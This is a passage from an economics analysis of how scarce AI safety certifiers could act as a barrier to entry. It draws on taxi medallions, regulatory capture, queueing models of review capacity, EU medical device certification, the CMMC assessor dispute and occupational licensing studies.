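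It also matters who receives the money. If the extra $60,000 were a fee paid to the treasury, the public could spend it on something else, and total surplus would rise to $2.4 million. Mankiw and Whinston suggest a licensing fee for this reason. They add that removing an artificial barrier to entry could leave society worse off.

An incumbent could quote that finding, but it assumes that firms sell the same product, and AI models differ a good deal in what they do well. When products differ, a newcomer also gives buyers more choice and can't capture all of that benefit as profit, so the market may end up with too few firms instead of too many. Mankiw and Whinston also find that the loss from having the wrong number of firms disappears as fixed costs become very small, provided that competition pushes prices down towards costs. But training a frontier model is expensive, so fixed costs in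 AI are large even without certification.

Incumbents would limit the market to fewer firms than is best for society. A single firm would earn $1.4 million a month after paying $200,000 for its certificate, more than two firms would earn together. But total surplus would be only $2.2 million, lower than with four firms.

### How New York's taxi drivers paid for a scarcity rent

A scarcity rent is hard to remove even after the people who first received it are gone. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) argued that many industries with special privileges do not seem to make special profits because investors pay in advance for what they expect the privilege to earn. Later owners make only a normal return on what they paid, but they would lose heavily if the government ended the privilege.

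New York's taxi medallions are a clear example. A medallion is a metal plate that gives a cab the right to pick up passengers who hail it in the street. *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022) traces the system to the Depression, when fewer people could afford taxis and unlicensed drivers undercut the companies that survived. Drivers went on strike in 1934, and in 1937 the city limited the number of cabs, mainly to protect drivers' incomes.

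There are also good safety reasons to regulate taxis. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, notes that passengers are especially vulnerable when they get into a stranger's car. But a city can check drivers and vehicles without fixing their number.

The medallion cost $10 in 1937. Because owners could sell it, the price rose to $5,000 by 1950, about $70,000 by 1980 and just over $200,000 by 2004. If a medallion brings in $20,000 a year more than a driver could earn from the same work without it, and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a buyer would pay up to $400,000 for it. A driver who borrows the $400,000 owes $20,000 a year in interest, so the whole benefit goes to the lender and the previous owner.

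Jacobs interviewed Alix, a driver who borrowed the full $385,000 price of a medallion in 2006. As medallions became more valuable, Alix borrowed about $100,000 more against the increase, partly to pay for a daughter's wedding. When Uber arrived, New York still reserved street hails for medallion cabs, but it did not count a request through a phone app as a street hail. Yellow cabs gave nearly 500,000 rides a day at the start of 2012 and around 350,000 four years later. The average price of a medallion fell from over $1 million in 2014 to $160,000 by 2018.

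Owners sued, claiming among other things that the city had taken their property, but lost. In November 2021 the city arranged an agreement that reduced many of their debts. The price of a medallion has not recovered. The city's taxi commissioner put it between $90,000 and $200,000 at a council hearing (citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025).

Not all of the lost value was scarcity rent. Rosenthal, a *New York Times* reporter, found in 2019 that a few industry leaders had artificially inflated medallion prices and steered drivers into reckless loans. The New York City Council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force* (2020) also blamed speculation, risky lending and weak oversight. The city had an interest in high prices because it sold new medallions, raising $359 million by auctioning 350 of them in 2014.

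In theory, compensating the incumbents offers a way out of Tullock's trap. In the AI example, users and the entrant gain $504,000 a month when the fourth firm enters, so they could cover the incumbents' $432,000 loss and still be $72,000 better off. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that such deals rarely happen because nobody can credibly promise to pay. An incumbent that gives up its protection today has to trust future legislatures to keep sending the money.

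### What would play the part of the medallion in AI?

An AI company probably couldn't sell its safety certificate separately, but investors can buy shares in the company. In the model, each incumbent's scarcity rent is about $1.7 million a year. If investors expect the rent to last and want a 10 per cent return, it adds about $17 million to the value of each company. Someone who buys shares at that higher price earns only the ordinary 10 per cent. If the certifier then admits the fourth firm, that shareholder loses money without having received a windfall, and so do employees who took part of their pay in shares.

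Debt could make the losses worse. Suppose an incumbent borrows to build a data centre and expects to repay the loan from sales at $40 a user. If the price falls to $36, the company may struggle to pay, so its lenders will also want to keep the fourth firm out. A government counting on the jobs or the tax revenue may sympathise with them.

The comparison with taxis has limits. A medallion owner like Alix had borrowed heavily to buy a single asset, while many shareholders own small stakes in hundreds of companies, possibly including the entrant. If the fourth firm attracts more users, it might also rent the extra computing power it needs from the same data centre. And AI models go out of date quickly, so investors may not pay much for an advantage that could disappear with the next generation. The trap would be most severe for a company with large debts and one main product, especially if its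 investors expected the shortage of certificates to last for years.

### Who asks for regulation?

Economists disagree about how often industries get the rules they want. Stigler (1971) argues in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many people now call this regulatory capture, a phrase Stigler's article never used, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

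Stigler asked why the American oil industry had sought import limits instead of cash. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and half that amount in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. But a cash subsidy would have drawn in new refineries, which would have taken a share of the subsidy. A barrier to entry keeps the benefit for existing firms. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and pointed out that the federal airline regulator had not approved any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

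A rule with a reasonable public purpose can contain details that only make sense as protection from competition. In the early 1930s, every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which can damage roads. The damage a truck does doesn't depend on how many railway stations it serves, but Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one station and just 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

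Stigler found that states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. Limits also tended to be stricter where roads were poor, so legislators may have been trying to protect the roads as well as the railways.

Industries do not always get the regulation they want, and when they do, the largest firms don't always benefit most. Stigler's figures show that the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, compared with 3.8 per cent for the largest. Small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. The FRONTIER Act's lighter duties for smaller developers fit that pattern. An essay in ProMarket (2021) also argues that industries have opposed new regulation too often for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation begins.

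Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that sincere campaigners and self-interested firms both matter in regulation. He had joined a White House agency in 1976 to review costly regulations and expected companies to welcome the help, but some feared that the reviewers would get rid of the rules. Yandle compares these companies to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they sell alcohol illegally when the legal sellers are closed. Baptists support the same laws because they object to drinking, and they provide a public argument that the bootleggers could not make for themselves.

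A person who fears an AI catastrophe and a company that fears lower prices could support the same safety licence. One company, or one executive, can also have both motives. Support for the licence is not enough to identify the motive, and a company's profit from it does not prove that the safety concern is mistaken.

Safety advocates and certified firms have different interests in the details of a certification law. Someone who cares only about safety should be happy with a demanding test that any competent firm can take promptly, while a company that cares only about its rent would prefer an easy test with very few places. A company's position on the number of certifiers is therefore better evidence of its motives than its position on safety testing in general.

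### The cost of fighting over a rent

In the first version of the model, keeping the fourth firm out costs society $72,000 a month. Economists once counted only this loss, because they regarded the extra profit as a transfer from customers to firms. In 1967 Tullock pointed out that firms spend real resources trying to get or keep that profit, including the time of lawyers who could have been doing something useful. If the incumbents spend $200,000 a month on lawyers and lobbyists and the entrant spends $150,000, the total cost to society is closer to $422,000 a month.

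Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking in a 1974 article on import licences in India and Turkey. When a government allocated licences according to the size of firms' factories, firms had a reason to build bigger factories than they needed. A similar waste could arise in AI if certifiers gave priority to applicants with the largest compliance departments. Companies would then hire compliance staff to move up the list, whether or not they made any model safer.

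Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, also counts the money that potential losers spend to defend themselves, such as a customer's campaign against a barrier to entry. The most that firms would be willing to spend is still an upper limit, and they may spend less. Some lobbying is also useful, as when a company shows legislators that a proposed test would miss a dangerous ability.

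### When incumbents have little to gain

An incumbent has no reason to pay for a barrier against competitors that would not enter anyway. With three firms in the market and a price of $40, a newcomer that must spend $40 or more to serve each user would stay out. Large AI companies may also have other ways to keep competitors out. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that they can use their control of computing power, data, models and the channels through which customers buy software. The more effective those methods are, the less incumbents gain from scarce certificates.

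Incumbents may also compete on price to keep their customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer whose business customer can later switch to an entrant. The more experience the customer has with the developer's model, the more cheaply it can adapt that model to new uses. If this effect is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer builds experience and stays. A barrier that kept the entrant out could remove this reason for a low fee.

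Incumbents that depend on the same reviewers as everyone else have a reason to want faster reviews. Suppose each new model needs its own certificate, and slow reviews keep an incumbent off the market for five months of the year. It earns $400,000 a month for the other seven, or $2.8 million a year. If more reviewers speed up the process enough for it to sell all year, but also let in the fourth firm, it earns $256,000 a month, or about $3.1 million a year, and is better off despite the new competitor. Incumbents no longer have this reason if they can go to the front of the queue or keep selling while they wait.

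A barrier is also worth little if customers can switch to a provider outside it. Stigler's example is a bus company, which gains little from keeping out other bus companies if its passengers can share private cars. In AI, the alternative might be a foreign provider that needs no certificate. If it offers a similar service for $22, the certified firms can't charge more than that, however few of them there are. Even if they kept all the users and divided them equally, a fourth certified firm would cost each of the other three only $13,000 a month instead of $144,000. They would gain more from persuading the government to restrict the foreign service. Stigler gives a similar example of butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine.

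## How a shortage of certifiers becomes a barrier to entry

In the running example, the fourth provider waits nine months for a reviewer. A real application can be delayed at several points, some before the firm files anything.

### Where an application can wait

First, a government has to accredit at least one certifier, which means checking that it is competent and independent of the firms it will assess. This can take years, and the law can also cap the number of certifiers, as Connecticut does with its limit of five IVOs. The certifier then needs a standard to test against. If nobody has agreed how much help with a cyberattack is too much, the reviewers have to work out a rule while the first applicant waits.

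After filing and signing a contract, the provider hands over its documents. If any are missing, the certifier returns the file, and the provider is responsible for that delay. The review itself requires people who understand both language models and a field such as virology, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Some tests also require a secure site, because reviewers may have to handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or may need classified information, as in the National Security Agency's tests under the June executive order. Reviewers who need classified information must also have a security clearance.

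Certification may also be short-lived. An aircraft design can stay in production for decades, but AI companies update their models several times a year, and if each update counts as a new product, the provider has to join the queue again.

The slowest of these steps sets the pace. Hiring twice as many experts achieves little if they all need the same secure room.

### How one extra review can halve the wait

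Suppose the certifier can complete 12 reviews a year, one at a time, so that a review takes a month on average. A queue will form even if fewer than 12 firms apply, because applications bunch together and some reviews drag on. The team can't save an idle month in spring for a busy autumn. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, applications arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from filing to decision, in years, is then

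1 / (capacity − applications)

with both counted per year. Nine applications a year give an average of 1/(12 − 9), a third of a year, or four months. Eleven give a full year, of which the review takes only one month. If the certifier then finds the staff for a thirteenth review, the average drops to six months.

Anyone who wanted to delay the fourth provider could do the reverse and reduce the certifier's capacity. If a certifier that can handle 13 reviews left one post vacant, it might lose 8 per cent of its capacity, but the wait would double. In the model of competition between three and four firms, each month without the fourth is worth $432,000 to the three incumbents together. Six extra months are worth about $2.6 million, probably far more than the salary the certifier saved.

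The cut would hardly show in the certifier's statistics. The certifier would still complete 11 reviews a year, because in the long run it decides as many cases as it receives, and it would refuse nobody. Its staff would even look more efficient, since they would be busy 92 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent. Only the waiting times would reveal the change, and the certifier could blame those on a run of difficult applications. But most certifiers with long queues are probably just short of money or people, so a long wait is not evidence that anyone planned it.

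The formula assumes a steady flow of applications, but some shortages start with a deadline. If a new law requires certificates for 24 products already on sale, a certifier that can do 12 reviews a year needs two years to finish them, even with no new applications. A long queue may also deter firms from applying, in which case its length understates demand.

### Why incumbents may prefer a priority lane

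Incumbents also wait in this queue, more often than anyone else, so they may accept a new competitor in return for faster reviews. If each of the three incumbents submits three updates a year and new firms submit two applications, there are 11 submissions a year. A thirteenth review slot would save an incumbent six months on each update, or 18 months in total, but it would also let the competitor in six months sooner, which would cost the incumbent $864,000. The incumbent gains from the slot only if each month of delay to an update costs it more than $48,000.

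With a priority lane, the incumbent no longer has to choose. Suppose reviewers put everything else aside when an incumbent's file arrives. The nine updates then wait only behind one another and take four months on average. But the lane adds no capacity, so entrants wait longer. The certifier still has 11 files open on average (11 a year, each open for an average of one year). Incumbents now account for three (nine a year, each open for a third of a year). The other eight belong to entrants, who file only two a year, so an entrant waits four years on average.

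| Arrangement | Average time for incumbents' updates | Average time for entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 12 reviews a year, one queue | 12 months | 12 months |
| 13 reviews a year, one queue | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 reviews a year, incumbents first | 4 months | 4 years |
| 12 reviews a year, six minor updates exempt | Under 2 months for the other three | Under 2 months |

If reviewers finish the file they are working on before starting an incumbent's, incumbents wait just under five months and entrants wait three years and nine months.

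There can be good reasons for such a lane. A security fix for a model that millions of people use should probably go ahead of a product that nobody uses yet. A lane for urgent fixes from any company would serve that purpose, however, while a lane for existing certificate holders would also speed up their routine releases. (American drug makers can even buy a faster review, through transferable priority vouchers.)

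Quick re-certification, in which reviewers check only what has changed, is less of a threat to newcomers. In the table's last row, six of the nine updates are too minor to need a review. That leaves five applications a year, and every applicant gets a decision in less than two months. But it is hard to decide which updates are minor. A small change to an AI model can affect its behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, and the developer has an incentive to call every update minor.

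Grandfathering, which exempts existing products from a new requirement, can make an incumbent indifferent to the queue for certification, because it can keep selling its old product while it waits. An entrant can't sell its product until it is certified. If the exemption ends when the product changes, the incumbent also has a reason not to change it, even to make it safer.

### Medical devices in Europe

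The European Union has tried several of these measures on medical devices. Private certifiers called notified bodies must approve pacemakers, implants and other riskier devices before they go on sale. After a French manufacturer was caught filling breast implants with industrial silicone, governments inspected the certifiers more strictly, and the number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 by 2017. That year a new Regulation set tougher rules for devices and made every notified body reapply for the right to certify them. Only 18 had that right in 2020 and 25 in 2021, the year the rules took effect, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' trade association.

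Devices already on sale also needed new certificates, so thousands of old products joined the queue. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission funded.

In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline for old devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk. Manufacturers could keep selling an old device if they applied for its new certificate by May 2024 and did not significantly change its design or purpose. Makers of new devices still had to get a certificate before selling them. This clearly favored incumbents, but without the extension hospitals could have lost many old devices they depended on. Newcomers may have gained a little too, because certifiers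 could spread the incumbents' reviews over more years.

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' main trade association, warned for years that there were too few notified bodies, and it also campaigned for later deadlines. It later asked for an end to routine five-year renewals and for a faster route for innovative devices. More notified bodies would have helped newcomers as much as incumbents, but later deadlines for old devices could directly help only firms that had such a device to sell.

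By early 2026 the EU had 53 notified bodies, including those for laboratory tests, but reviews were still slow. In the Austrian institute's survey that March, 62 per cent of the bodies that had certified manufacturers' quality systems reported taking 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate. When the certificate also covered a product, 41 per cent reported taking longer than 18 months. Because a few large certifiers handle much of the work, these shares of certifiers don't measure the average manufacturer's wait, and the number of certifiers is a poor measure of capacity. Among Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

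The certifiers are also responsible for less than half of the delay. A Commission survey published in August 2025 found that a file spends 58 per cent of the time with the manufacturer, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. In the 2026 survey, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. A lack of resources accounted for just 30 of the 524 reasons the bodies gave for refusing applications. That number probably understates the problem, since it excludes manufacturers that gave up without applying after a busy certifier told them what dates were available.

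As in the queue example, firms that already have certificates file a large share of the applications. Of the 32,898 that the Austrian National Public Health Institute counted, 9,724 were for changes to existing certificates.

The effect on competition is harder to establish. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. But the companies were responding both to longer waits and to stricter evidence requirements, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

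The EU has now set time limits for certifiers. *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, by the consultancy I3CGlobal, lists 30 days for checking an application and signing the contract, 120 for auditing the quality system, 90 for reviewing the technical documents and 20 for the decision, a total of 260 days. If the limits exclude the time a file spends with the manufacturer, many notified bodies may already meet them, because their 42 per cent share of an 18-month process is only about 230 days. A time limit would make a deliberate slowdown easier to spot, but it would not increase the number of trained reviewers.

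### When the first applicant waits longest

Missing standards can hurt the leading firm more than its followers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews high-risk medical devices itself. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first device of each new type spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review than later ones, or roughly 28 months compared with 21. Stern estimates that the cost of this delay is at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

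Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. A plausible explanation is that reviewers spend part of their time on the pioneer's application deciding what to ask for, and don't have to repeat that work for followers.

Stern (2013), answering a question about the research, explained that a delay of this kind shortens the time a pioneering device maker has the market to itself, while drug approval has the opposite effect. An AI company whose model is the first with some dangerous ability could face the same problem as the device maker. It would wait while the certifier invented a test, and its competitors would then get through the same test more quickly.

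Small firms may still suffer most. *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, describes Stern's finding that the delay makes smaller device developers less likely to be pioneers. An AI newcomer could also be a pioneer if its model worked differently from the incumbents' models and the existing tests did not fit it.

### The argument over America's defence assessors

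A government can suspend a certification scheme over a shortage of certifiers without settling whether the shortage existed. The US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to make contractors prove that they protect sensitive information. The scheme began in November 2025 with a first phase based on self-assessment. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor.

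On 13 July the Department of War suspended the second phase. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and the loss of innovative companies from the defence industry. According to Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026), the announcement also cited a shortage of assessors.

*Are there really too few CMMC assessors* (2026), by Summit 7, a company that helps contractors comply, disputes the shortage. It calculates that there were enough qualified assessors in July for about 433 teams. It assumes that only half were active and that each could do two assessments a month, which gives a capacity of 433 assessments. Contractors received 207 certificates that month, 48 per cent of that capacity. Certifiers with that much spare capacity should have almost no queue. Summit 7 concludes that most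 contractors were not ready for an assessment.

The 207 certificates come from official data, but the capacity figure depends on Summit 7's assumptions. ISI Defense, a competitor, estimates in *CMMC Bottleneck* that assessors used only 8 per cent of their capacity in one month. It adds that when contractors are unprepared, assessors turn to advice and mock assessments, so some of the apparently idle capacity may not be available. Both companies sell help with preparation, so they stand to gain if contractors think preparation is the problem.

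A shortage could still have developed later. The department once estimated that contractors would need 16,610 certificates a year at the peak, or about 1,400 a month, more than three times the capacity in Summit 7's model. Summit 7 expects the supply of assessors to reach that level by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing at the recent rate. A rush before the November deadline might have overwhelmed assessors sooner. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck*, an advertisement by an assessor, offers appointments "well into 2027" and promotes early certification as a competitive advantage.

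Another assessor, Redspin, told contractors after the suspension that a certificate would preserve their "market position", particularly because assessors were scarce. These sales pitches don't prove that any contractor has earned a scarcity rent. But a contractor that paid for a certificate because of one would have a reason to hope that assessors stayed scarce.

The suspension itself could leave fewer people to carry out outside assessments if they return. Assessors have to hire and train people before the work arrives, and Summit 7 had heard by August that some were laying people off. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and that over half supported the pause. In late October the department's task force outlined some short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI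 offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

### Who can assess AI systems at the end of 2026

The EU has also postponed part of its AI Act because the assessment system was not ready. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that controls part of a medical device. Most providers of systems like the applicant-screening software can do their own assessments, but a notified body must assess some biometric systems and many medical AI products.

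These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The official reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities and the assessment system.

Device certifiers doubt that the extra time will be enough. Team-NB, which represents them, said in May 2026 that countries might not be able to start designating notified bodies under the AI Act until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for certifiers to be approved and then assess the products, and Team-NB expects bottlenecks. Its members would benefit from an easier approval process, but the history of the device rules makes its forecast believable.

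The new law is meant to bring in certifiers faster. Where the product rules allow it, a firm can file one application to become a notified body under both those rules and the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for products may also assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This gives incumbent certifiers a head start, which is sensible if they can already do most of the work. This period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so these firms will need approval under the AI Act to continue.

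The law also has a grandfathering rule that lets a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties apply keep selling that type and model without a new certificate until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches an identical system after the duties apply must meet every requirement. The advantage may be brief for AI products that change every few months, but could last for years for a machine with a long working life.

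The AI Act doesn't require a certificate for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Their providers have separate duties, which the Commission's AI Office enforces. The office also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment, so the company can't turn to another certifier when the Commission is slow.

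Some U.S. states are starting to require or regulate AI audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a new Illinois law that requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has created a register of AI auditors and will forbid anyone not on it from offering audits, while Virginia is only studying how to license IVOs. The coalition also lists California's SB 813 as enacted, in a form that sets up working groups on IVO standards, but the Institute for Law & AI counted the bill as having failed. Illinois has thus created demand for auditors without waiting for proof that they are available, whereas the FRONTIER Act would delay its IVO requirement until at least one IVO could take a client.

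There is no official count of the organisations that can assess a frontier model. The best known include Britain's AI Security Institute, which launched in 2023 with £100 million from the government and has reported having more than 100 technical staff. The American non-profit METR secured about $17 million through a philanthropic fund in 2024, and Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking abilities, announced $80 million in investment in 2025. These sums are far smaller than the $10 billion in AI spending that the FRONTIER Act uses to define a very large developer. But we can't work out from funding how many reviews the organisations could complete in a year, because their staff also do research, and a team that is excellent at testing for cyberattacks may be unable to judge a biological risk.

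Claims of a shortage in AI therefore rest mostly on expert judgement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Measuring a shortage as the EU does for devices would require counts of applications and completed reviews, and records of how long each file spent with the developer and with the certifier. Few AI developers have to apply for certification yet, so there is no comparable queue to measure.

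Competition for experts is easier to see. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Both work on policy rather than model testing, but testers can get similar offers. An AI company may hire a certifier's best reviewer only because it wants a good employee, but if the certifier was already near capacity, the loss could make its other applicants wait months longer.

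## Evidence from occupational licensing

Few AI developers have needed a safety certificate yet, but American states have licensed workers for more than a century. About one in five employed adults in the United States holds an occupational licence, according to *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022). Barbers, lawyers and truck drivers need one. Economists have studied how much licence holders gain and whether customers benefit.

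### Why a profession may set the bar too high

Friedman noticed that pressure to license a trade comes from its own members, who usually end up running the licensing board, and rarely from customers who have been cheated. A survey he quotes found that three quarters of American boards in the 1950s consisted entirely of licence holders. Requirements also tend to grow. In 1929, none of the 18 states in one study required barbers to graduate from a barber college. By the 1950s, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of classes, followed by an apprenticeship.

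Friedman also doubted that licences improve the service people receive. If only excellent doctors may practise, there will be fewer doctors, and some patients will go to an unqualified healer or to nobody. At a meeting of lawyers, a colleague of Friedman's asked whether it would be absurd to ban all cars worse than a Cadillac. An audience member liked the comparison and replied that the country needed lawyers of Cadillac quality.

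The theoretical case for licences starts from Akerlof's problem of hidden quality. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, showed that a minimum standard can help when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. In Akerlof's used-car market, quality runs from 0 to 2 and no car is sold. Suppose the government bans every car with quality below two thirds. The average quality of the rest is four thirds. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so they will pay 2, and at that price even the owner of the best car is willing to sell. The ban removes a third of the cars, but all the others sell. Society gets eight ninths of the gains it would get if everyone could see every car's quality.

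If the government raises the minimum quality to 1, buyers will pay 2.25, and the owner of a car of quality 1.8 will make 0.45 on the sale instead of 0.20. But cars of quality between two thirds and 1 can no longer be sold either, so society gets only three quarters of the possible gains. Sellers who can easily meet a standard therefore have a reason to want it higher than is best for everyone. Leland similarly concluded that professions are likely to choose too high a standard if they set it themselves.

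A minimum standard may not help even when someone outside the profession sets it. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, reworked Leland's model with different assumptions about suppliers' costs and found that a minimum standard could help or harm society. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland also thought certification would probably work better than licensing.

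Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, finds that both licences and certificates tend to help customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't. A hospital might pay more for a rigorously tested AI system, while a student who wants help with spelling would rather have a cheap one. Shapiro also warns that certificates can lead professionals to train more than is useful to impress customers.

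### How much a licence adds to pay

In 2008, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed about 2,500 American workers to find out how many needed a licence and how it affected their pay. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), they reported that licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers without a licence. The difference was much smaller for workers with a government certificate that the law did not require them to have, as Friedman's argument about certified accountants predicts.

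Licensed workers may also be more capable in ways the survey didn't measure, and would then earn more even without a license. Kleiner and Soltas tried to avoid this problem by comparing whole occupations across states. For example, dental assistants are licensed in Minnesota but not in neighbouring Wisconsin, and electricians are licensed in Arizona but not in New Mexico. They used national survey data from 2015 onwards to examine how an occupation fares in states that license an unusually large share of its workers, after adjusting for general differences between states and between occupations.

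"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimates that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, and reduces the number of people in the occupation by 29 per cent. Customers pay more, but they also value the work more highly, which offsets about 80 per cent of the price increase. Society loses about 12 per cent of the value that workers and customers get from the occupation.

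Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the 15 per cent wage increase covers only about 60 per cent of the cost of the time newcomers must give up for training. The increase is therefore not a scarcity rent, and workers as a group lose from the licence, bearing 70 per cent of the total loss.

Workers already in the occupation can do much better than later entrants if the state grandfathers them, because they get the higher wage without the training that later entrants must complete. Kleiner and Soltas note that this would explain why existing workers often support licensing. The first owners of New York's taxi medallions had the same advantage over later buyers.

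These estimates come from occupations that only some states license, so they provide little evidence about surgeons, whom every state licenses. Customers seem to value licences more in occupations that more states license. When Kleiner and Soltas extend that pattern to occupations licensed everywhere, they estimate that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50 per cent, enough to make it worth having. They also assume that nobody outside the sale gets hurt, but note that this could be wrong in construction, where a badly built wall may fall on a passer-by.

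### Harder exams when more lawyers apply

A test that becomes harder when more people want to take it would be better evidence of a deliberate effort to keep newcomers out than a high wage, which doesn't prove intent.

In *The Impact of Potential Labor Supply on Licensing Exam Difficulty*, Pagliero (2013) studied this effect in the American bar exam, which most lawyers must pass before they can practise. Each state chooses its own pass mark, but part of the exam is the same everywhere, so the pass marks of 37 states can be put on a common scale. The differences are large. If 79 per cent of a group of candidates would pass at Alabama's standard, only 39 per cent of the same group would pass at California's.

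A simple comparison of states could mislead, because weaker candidates may avoid states with hard exams. Pagliero therefore predicted the number of bar exam candidates from the number of students who had started law school in the state three years earlier. Those students could hardly have known how the pass mark would change. The results suggest that when the number of candidates doubles, the exam becomes about 8 per cent harder. In a typical state, the pass rate would drop from 73 per cent to 36 per cent.

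Pagliero concludes that the harder exam cancels about half of the increase in new lawyers, but that calculation applies the lower pass rate only to the extra candidates. The effect is larger if everyone faces the harder exam. Doubling the number of candidates from 100 to 200 would then produce no extra lawyers, since 73 of the 100 would have passed the easier exam and about 72 of the 200 would pass the harder one.

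The exact figure is uncertain. The 8 per cent estimate relies on only 14 of the 37 states, those that changed their pass marks during the period. A simpler method, which follows each of these states over time without using law school enrolment, gives a much smaller effect. The pass rate would fall only to 61 per cent, so by Pagliero's count the harder exam would cancel about 15 per cent of the increase.

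The motive is uncertain too. A board that cares only about the public might also raise the pass mark when there are more candidates, because it can be more selective without leaving clients short of lawyers. But boards say they set the pass mark only to protect the public from incompetent lawyers, and rarely mention the number of candidates when they change it. If competence were the only consideration, it's hard to see why the pass mark should depend on the number of candidates.

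The exam does seem to keep a good many people out. A study by Kyle Rozema, which used data from 1980 to 2019, estimated that abolishing it would increase the supply of lawyers by 16 per cent, according to the ABA Journal's *How could alternative licensure alter lawyer labor supply?*

Local control can also make a test arbitrary. *Entry rules and fairness in regulated professions* (Buonanno, Pagliero and Puca, 2026) found extreme differences in difficulty and unfair admissions in Italy, where districts ran their own bar exams. Something similar could happen in AI if several IVOs applied their own tests to the same kind of model.

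### Doctors and the cap of 1997

American doctors' organisations have campaigned for fewer doctors and, later, for more. Medical graduates must work in a hospital as residents, or trainees, before they can get a full licence. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, is the largest funder of this training.

In early 1997 the American Medical Association, the Association of American Medical Colleges and four other organisations warned that the country would soon have too many doctors. They wanted the government to fund fewer residents, closer to the number of graduates from American medical schools. That August, Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would fund at each hospital, generally at its 1996 level.

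The predicted surplus of doctors never came. By 2006 the Association of American Medical Colleges was calling for medical schools to admit 30 per cent more students, and both associations later supported bills to fund 14,000 more residents. By the end of 2022 Congress had agreed to fund only 1,200. Many hospitals train more residents than Medicare pays for, so the cap has slowed growth in the number of doctors but not stopped it.

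The reversal is evidence against the idea that doctors' organisations always try to limit competition. Government advisers had also predicted a surplus in the 1990s, so the organisations may have sincerely expected one. But they had an interest in both campaigns. Practising doctors stood to gain from fewer competitors in 1997, and the medical colleges' association also represents teaching hospitals, which benefit when the government pays for trainees.

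Whatever the motives were, the cap has been much harder to remove than to introduce, because every extra resident costs the government money. A legislature that funded only enough AI reviewers for the applications it expected could make the same mistake.

### A dental board and its cheaper competitors

The motive is much clearer in a dispute over teeth whitening in North Carolina. Dentists began offering the treatment in the 1990s. Around 2003, non-dentists began offering it for less, often in salons and shopping malls. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists.

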